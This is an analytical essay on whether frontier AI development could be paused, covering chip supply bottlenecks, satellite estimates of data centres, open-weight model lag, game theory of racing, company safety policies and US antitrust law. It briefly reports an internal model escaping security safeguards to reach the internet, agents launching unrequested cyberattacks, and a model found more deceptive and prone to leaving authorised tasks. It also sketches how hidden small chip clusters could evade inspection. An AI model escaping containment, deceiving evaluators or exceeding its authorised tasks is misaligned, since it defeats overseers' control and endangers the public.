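GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest compute estimate of any model in the database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Some 300,000 H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak, would take 90 days to do that much computation. A developer buying chips now would choose newer ones, such as the B300, which has the capacity of about 2.5 H100s. Roughly 120,000 B300s would be enough, at a cost of nearly $5 billion. *How to Use GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI Model Jensen Huang Called AGI* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive credited the model to more than 100,000 Nvidia "systems", which is close to this rough estimate if he meant chips.

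The developer still has the chips when the run ends. If they last four years, a 90-day run uses up about $300 million of their value, not counting electricity, buildings, staff and earlier experiments. A newcomer could therefore rent the chips for much less than they cost to buy. But very few companies have enough chips in one place to rent out, and a government could order those companies not to.

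*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems with more than 100,000 chips, hardware costs in the billions and the power consumption of a medium-sized city. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Matching what the leaders did a year or two ago is much cheaper. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. About 1,300 H100 chips could do that in 90 days, and they would cost around $40 million at 2025 prices. Hundreds of companies and universities could afford that, as could almost any government.

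### Four bottlenecks in making a chip

Making an AI chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print billions of transistors on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. Export controls keep these machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects no Chinese equivalent until after 2030. Chinese factories can print each layer in several passes with older machines, but this is slower, more expensive and more error-prone.

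A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, then has to develop a reliable process for using the machines. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips. Its process for Nvidia's newest generation fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits 113 million. A larger piece of silicon is also more likely to contain a fault, which is probably why Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, shrank the pieces in its latest chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres.

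The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Manufacturers stack memory chips and connect the stacks to the processor beside them with thousands of very fine connections. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, and the American company Micron make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. Chinese versions are two generations behind, and Epoch AI thinks the shortage of high-bandwidth memory now limits Huawei more than anything else. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output of computing power might stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

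Design is the least restrictive of these bottlenecks, since Google and Amazon design AI chips too, but catching up still takes years. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's software is also more mature, so its customers get more work out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million.

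The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than anything in biology has been. A handful of governments could together limit nearly all new chips, because each has authority over a company that the others can't easily replace. A laboratory in 1974, by contrast, could prepare its own enzymes and send plasmids to a colleague by post.

Amir thinks the existing controls show the opposite. He writes that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year after the United States tightened them, so "capability migrated rather than disappeared". He is right that China did not stop, but making phone chips does not prove that it can make AI chips by the million, and the 2026 figures suggest that it can't yet. A teardown showed that even Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

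Smuggling is a more serious weakness. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, enough to buy nearly 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price. Limits on new chips also don't affect chips already installed. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months, so the longer governments wait to impose a moratorium, the more chips they will have to account for.

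### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite images provide evidence of the difference in chip supply. In November 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and counted the cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings could get rid of, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips. Three seemed to be running, judging partly by vapour above a cooling tower and coloured traces that moving fans had left in an image. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

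The Chinese site at Horinger has an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Bogaart and colleagues put China's share of the world's AI compute since 2022 at about 10 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the United States.

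This large gap would delay China more than exclude it. At 40 per cent of peak performance, Colossus 2 could do the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra in a little over three weeks. Horinger would need about 11 months, and probably longer in practice because Huawei's software is weaker. A government that secretly kept training through a one-year pause could therefore complete a run of that size at one site, provided the site already existed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Horinger has cost about $6.4 billion so far, and construction on that scale takes time and is hard to hide.

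Brookings was therefore too pessimistic about detection, at least for the largest projects. Two analysts with commercial photographs could tell which of Huawei's buildings were operating, whereas nobody outside UCSF could have seen its uncertified plasmid. But the analysts could not see what the chips were doing, and a data centre answering customers' questions may look just like one training a forbidden model.

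### How AI results spread

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company still planned to publish the weights, so that other organisations could run the model on their own machines and modify it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file would fit on a single large hard drive, so copying it costs almost nothing. Running it is harder because the file would fill the memory of about 20 of Huawei's best chips, which is an obstacle for a hobbyist but not for a company or a government.

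A moratorium cannot take back the capabilities of open-weight models that have already been released. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test by Epoch AI in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently, because the stronger model has in effect already found good solutions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, names distillation as one of three American sources that helped Chinese companies stay close to the frontier, along with smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented in data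 centres just outside China. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could make a frontier pause more effective. If the leading companies stopped releasing stronger models, their followers would run out of better answers to copy. They could still learn from existing models and make their own discoveries, so they would keep advancing, but probably more slowly than their recent record suggests.

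AI methods spread through published papers and through the researchers who know them, as methods do in biology. Herbert Boyer took gene splicing from his university laboratory to Genentech, and researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French AI company Mistral in 2023. A moratorium can stop a company from using its chips, but researchers who leave the company still know which methods worked.

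### Are open-weight models three months behind, or seven?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long the public waits for an open-weight model as good as the leading companies' products. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open-weight model had appeared since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

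In October, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was then the leading open-weight model. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores rest on only a few tests.

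Part of the difference is timing, because Epoch AI measured the lag before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public. The skill being measured also matters. Epoch AI's index of general ability shows an average lag of four months since January 2026, so open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in most things. Some developers may prefer this larger lag in hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights. That can't explain the October figure, which is for another company's model, but it could widen the gap in later comparisons.

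The estimated lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even unintentionally, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these figures also leave out models that companies have built but not released. The lag between the best model in any American laboratory and the best one anyone can download is therefore probably longer than three months. Even so, every estimate is under a year, far less time than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty.

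### A fixed limit weakens every year

The rate of algorithmic progress determines how quickly a compute limit loosens. Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* every year. After *t* years:

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ g^t

Estimates made in 2024 for language models put *g* at about three. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured a related quantity, the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks. That price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the price of DNA sequencing ever fell. The drop includes savings unrelated to training, such as cheaper chips and cheaper ways of running a model, so 13 is best treated as a high value for *g*.

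The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 1/940 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how three rates of progress would affect that limit.

| Value of *g* | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run after two years | Time until a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra is legal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | About 10 years |
| 3 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | About 6 years |
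| 13 | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | Under 3 years |

These figures assume that an improvement helps small and large models equally, which is far from certain, and that research continues at a constant speed. A moratorium that stopped large experiments would probably slow research. AI systems that help with research would speed it up, as Amodei says they already do.

Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the limit. But if *g* is three, the parties would have to lower it to about 10^23 FLOP within two years just to hold capability constant. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that much computation in under seven months. Enforcement would then have to extend to small firms and university departments, and the people able to break the rule would start to resemble the people who can edit genes.

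The list of forbidden experiments in the 1974 letter did not weaken in this way, because it named kinds of experiment. Better enzymes could let more people do a forbidden experiment, but it would still be forbidden.

### Training spread over the internet

If developers could train large models on chips scattered around the world, they could easily avoid a rule about large data centres. Such training is difficult because chips training a model together have to keep exchanging their adjustments to the weights. Epoch AI notes that even inside a data centre, chips spend some of their time idle while they wait for data, and internet connections are far slower than the links there. Researchers have partly solved this problem by letting each site work alone for longer and send smaller updates, though this usually makes training less efficient.

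Small training runs would be easier to hide during a moratorium than large ones. Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Suppose a developer hid its chips in groups of 16 H100s and ran them for a year at 20 per cent of their peak performance. Ten groups would be enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which a small organisation could plausibly manage in secret. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take more than 9,000 groups, or about 150,000 chips. The developer would have to obtain and power all those chips and keep everyone involved quiet.

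Spreading out the chips also requires at least as many of them, and generally more, so it undermines limits on how many chips can be in one place much more than limits on chip production and sales.

### Which kinds of moratorium would be easier?

Developing a new AI capability first is very different from reproducing it later, but the common claim that AI is harder to pause than genetic engineering treats the two as one problem. A limit on the largest training runs addresses the first, and it would be easier to enforce than anything the biologists attempted because few companies can afford such runs, even fewer suppliers make the equipment, and the data centres are visible from orbit. Persuading the companies to accept the limit is much harder, because so much money is involved. The limit would also work better for a year or two than for ten, since algorithmic progress would steadily bring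 the forbidden capability within reach of more developers.

Limits on chip production would hold up better against training spread over the internet. They would be strongest while China still depends on foreign memory chips and has no advanced lithography machines of its own, a period that Epoch AI forecasts will last until about 2030.

A ban on release can work only if the model's weights aren't already public. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did for all its customers in June 2026 when the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend its most capable models. Nobody can switch off Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its weights are public. A ban on publishing weights could still cover future models, but every capable developer would have to join. If Moonshot alone refused, people everywhere could download the models it published.

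Physical constraints are least useful for enforcing a ban on AI research. A better training method may be a page of mathematics, which is easier to send abroad than a plasmid and can't be detected by satellite. Chip limits would slow such research only to the extent that testing new methods takes a lot of compute.

A ban on superintelligence would have the advantage of taking effect before superintelligence exists. With no weights to download and no answers to distil, anyone who wanted to break the ban would have to do the expensive work of developing superintelligence themselves. How long that protection lasts depends on how much compute superintelligence requires, which is unknown.

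## Would a company slow down if its rivals did not?

Several times in 2026, leading AI companies held back models or delayed training, generally for weeks rather than years, without waiting for their rivals to do the same. None is known to have stopped its research for long while the others carried on. Anthropic had promised to do so if it could not make its models safe enough in time, but dropped that promise in February 2026.

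### What a company stands to lose

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because the company had to publish them before it sold shares to the public in November. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times that of a year earlier. Much of that revenue depends on having a model that customers prefer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter, partly because people disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Revenue still rose 47 per cent from the previous quarter, so a few months with a less popular model slowed Anthropic's growth but didn't ruin the company. A company that stopped for a year would fall much further behind.

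Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A pause in training would not cancel these commitments, but it would free some chips to serve customers. Those chips could replace some of the computing power that Anthropic arranges at short notice and at higher prices, on which it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter. A pause might therefore do little harm to its profits in the first months, but it would hurt them later, as customers moved to rivals' newer models while the company still had to pay for its data centres.

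Recursive self-improvement adds to the pressure not to slow down. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warned investors in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

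Staff can push a company to slow down or to keep going. Researchers who joined to build the best models might leave for a rival during a long pause, but some people leave because the company is going too fast. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

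Anthropic's outside shareholders can't vote out leaders who decide to pause. According to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for the company to raise money and to reward staff with stock.

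The first test of investors' reaction came on 30 November, eleven days after the flotation, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the delay was short. Still, the rise suggests that a listed company can announce a delay of some weeks without its share price falling.

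### A game between two companies

A game shows why a company might race even if it would prefer everyone to pause. Two companies each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause or race. The table gives each company's payoff for each combination of its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 1 |

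If its rival pauses, a company gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If its rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

It does not help for the company to trust its rival more. Let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. The expected payoffs are:

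pausing = 3p

racing = 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

Racing is ahead of pausing by exactly 1 whatever *p* is, so an expected penalty above 1 for racing would make pausing the better choice. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The fine therefore has to be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and above 10 if they catch one in ten.

Trust matters if one payoff changes. Suppose racing alone yields 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the company's managers think a rushed model could cause an accident that ruins them too. Racing is now worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so pausing, which is worth 3p, is better when p is above one half. Both companies will pause if each is fairly confident that the other will, and both will race if neither is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that some scholars see the race between states as this kind of "trust dilemma".

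Penalties and trust can partly replace each other in this second game. With an expected penalty of *c* for racing, a company pauses when *p* is above (1 − c) ÷ 2. A penalty of 0.5, which would change nothing in the first game, lowers the confidence a company needs from 50 per cent to 25 per cent.

Which game the companies are in depends largely on how much they value a lead and how dangerous they think racing is. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Even a risk that high may not change a company's choice, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would also hit a company that paused. Fear of catastrophe therefore lowers the payoff from pausing alone as well as the payoff from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which competition makes firms deploy AI as fast as possible even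 though they expect to lose by it. In its two-firm model, even firms that account for their own losses from a global catastrophe deploy too early, because each ignores the other's equal loss.

### What the game leaves out

Real companies have more than one rival. Suppose a company in the second game has four rivals and needs all of them to pause. If the rivals decide independently, the company has to believe that each is about 84 per cent likely to pause. If each is only 75 per cent likely to pause, all four will do so less than a third of the time.

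Companies also choose repeatedly, so they can respond to what the others did last month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms whose capabilities grow while safety research advances more slowly. In one possible outcome, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause as long as capabilities are not too far beyond what safety research can handle. Each holds back because it expects the other to resume racing if it races. This is more hopeful than the single game, but the firms could also settle into permanent racing, even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities.

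*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh with much the same set-up. In the model, firms can keep racing permanently if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, and a pause is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Secrecy is a serious problem for AI companies, because each knows its rivals' products but not the unreleased models those rivals use internally.

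The payoffs in the table may also be too pessimistic about racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players get 2 each per round if both develop unsafely, but only 1 each if both develop safely. Unsafe development also carries a risk of losing everything, which builds up over the race. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of surviving, so the unsafe pair does worse once the total risk is above about 13 per cent. People who disagree about the size of the risk can therefore disagree about whether a race is bad for the companies at all.

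The game's largest omission is the effect on everyone outside the two companies. The payoffs measure only what is good for the companies, and an outcome worth 1 to each of them could be far worse for the public.

### Promises to pause

No leading company paused after the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next flagship model, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company. The first game would predict this, since each company had little reason to expect the others to stop and nobody could penalise it for continuing.

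Some companies did promise to stop under certain conditions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the first version of Anthropic's safety policy. In September 2023 the company defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one required. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level, whether or not its rivals did the same.

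Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the stricter measures (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* summarises the argument that a company that pauses alone lets other developers take the lead, and reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic replaced the promise with a non-binding roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which will be reviewed externally.

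Anthropic's new policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and TIME reported in February that the company would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* behaves similarly. Anthropic would have to judge for itself whether it was leading, which is hard when rivals keep their best models private.

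Anthropic's rivals had already allowed for competition in their policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI kept the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledged the adjustment and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. After Anthropic's revision, none of the three companies firmly promised to stop regardless of what the others did. Semafor noted in its report on the change that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that a company could not slow down alone without help from regulators.

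Anthropic's reasoning is sound if it is in the first game, where pausing alone gains nothing. But in the second game, companies pause because they trust each other to, and a company that withdraws its promise when competition becomes intense gives rivals little reason to trust it. Anthropic may have been honest about what it would have done anyway, but the change still made any later promise from an AI company less convincing.

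By June Anthropic was asking for the option of a joint pause. It would support one if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). In a report published the day before Anthropic's, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments should set the rules rather than "private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

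### The threshold Anthropic met in November

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met one of the thresholds in its safety policy, for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Zinner explains that AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that two years' progress at the earlier rate takes one year. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further. A company can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

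It was already hard to tell in the summer whether Anthropic had crossed the line. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures in the unpublished version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the line by mid-July.

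Meeting the threshold did not require the company to stop. The policy's plans for this stage include recording all critical development work, using AI to watch for security threats from staff and models, and doing more research on security and alignment. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Twenty days later, Amodei announced voluntary measures that slowed some of its work.

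### Withheld and delayed models

The best-known case of restraint in 2026 began in April, when Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because it was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. An outside review by Epoch AI confirmed that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting such flaws. General customers waited about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The company presumably lost sales during the delay, but it still overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, at close to $1 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

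OpenAI held back a model in September for a different reason. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision probably delayed its new flagship model by about a month.

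In September, OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This was a more significant step because it affected what the company could build as well as what it could sell. But OpenAI was responding to a particular failure, and losing control of a model gave it its own reasons to pause and investigate.

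Anthropic's measures of 30 November did not follow an incident, according to Amodei. Parekh gives the fullest list and notes that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments:

- **Training delay:** pretraining, the first stage of training, of the next model will start in January at the earliest instead of November.
- **Waiting period:** for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable.
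- **Release pause:** new frontier models will not go on general release until Anthropic has better classifiers, the software that detects attempts at misuse.
- **Staff:** dozens of technical employees have moved from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). If Anthropic's lead is three months, it is giving up nearly half of it. The loss may be smaller, since the delay does not cover the rest of the company's research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Researchers can keep improving their methods until January, which may improve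 the training run.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants a law to require. During those two weeks Anthropic can still use the new model for safety work and its older models for anything. The release pause came three weeks after the company had published the safety report for its newest model, so it gave up less than it would have if another launch had been due. Moving over a hundred staff, several of them senior, may matter more than the wait or the pause. It is a large loss to the teams that build the models, and a rival would have to give up a lot to match it.

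| Step | What stopped | What could continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General sale, for about two months | Use by Anthropic and its partners; all research |
| OpenAI's training delay, September 2026 | Training of its most powerful models | Research and sales of existing models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release of that model | Development of its successor |
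| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Other research, including research done with AI |
| Anthropic's waiting period, from November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Safety work with it; any work with older models |
| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Internal use |

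Delaying a release and stopping research have different effects on the race. A company that withholds a model loses revenue from it but can still use it internally, and rivals cannot learn from its answers, so the company may even extend its lead. A release delay can protect the public from misuse without slowing the growth of capabilities. The two training delays and the 14-day wait are the only steps in the table that limit development directly, and no company has said it will stop research on better methods.

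In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own. A month later, Anthropic did so slightly. The record is consistent with a company that will give up part of its lead for safety but does not intend to lose the lead altogether.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei's theory of how one careful company can change the others is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a safety practice is possible and rivals copy it because employees, customers and journalists reward it. For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

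In the game, he is trying to raise the payoff from being careful, which needs no agreement between the companies and no inspectors. There is some evidence for this approach beyond his own account, since GovAI says company safety policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence is not worth the acceleration. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, and it draws its rivals into both races, while the safety standard at the top is still "woefully inadequate". He also notes Amodei's concession that the approach works to some extent from second place, which undermines the case for staying in front. And he worries that job candidates may say they value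 a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would mislead other companies about what talented people want.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a blunter reply, a statement of 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise that Anthropic dropped in February. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers included safety researchers who fear AI and accelerationists who want it sooner. These groups are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, but many of the signers evidently think its conduct does not match its warnings.

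Amodei can answer that if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies would lead, and that Anthropic did give something up when it took its later measures. The first argument is reasonable while rivals are only months behind. But it would also justify almost any speed as long as a more reckless company is close behind, and every company in the race can make the same argument about another.

The race to the top has worked best for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a safety policy. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, which was the hardest part of its policy to keep. Whether OpenAI and Google adopt something like the 14-day wait will be a better test of Amodei's theory than his recruiting story, because a company that waits alone lets its rivals gain two weeks on it.

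## Could rival companies agree to slow down together?

A company loses no ground by waiting two weeks if its rivals also wait. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said within hours of one another that they supported a slower pace. As far as is publicly known, they did not follow this with a joint promise to slow down, and such a promise might be illegal in the United States.

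### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

On 12 September, in the first of his two essays on pacing, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination in democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
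3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second depends on its rivals, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wrote partly in response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, and he urged every frontier company to act as if this had happened to it.

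The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The table, based on *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White), lists what each leader praised separately from what he promised.

| Leader | Response | Specific promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Called embedded evaluators "a great idea" | OpenAI will have them too |
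| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (also called xAI) | Supported the proposal | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction "correct", but thought parts of the plan needed another look | None reported |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Supported independent evaluators, but wanted AI's benefits to spread faster | None reported |

Altman promised to let people look inside OpenAI. White reports no date, rate of progress or postponed training run from any of the four. Nadella also said that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", which is a problem for the second step, since a handful of companies would set the pace.

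### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the essay and the public replies to it, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for permission to slow down together.

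The plaintiffs, who are subscribers, rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law that prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how a court would apply it to a pause. The court would first look for an agreement. A company that stops on its own has not made one, and the plaintiffs may struggle to show that four executives made one by praising the same essay on the same day.

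If there was an agreement, the court would decide how strictly to judge it. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", which means the companies don't get to justify them. An agreement to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like a limit on output.

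Safety might not be a valid defence even under the gentler test. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, which the Court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards a monitored AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from individual states.

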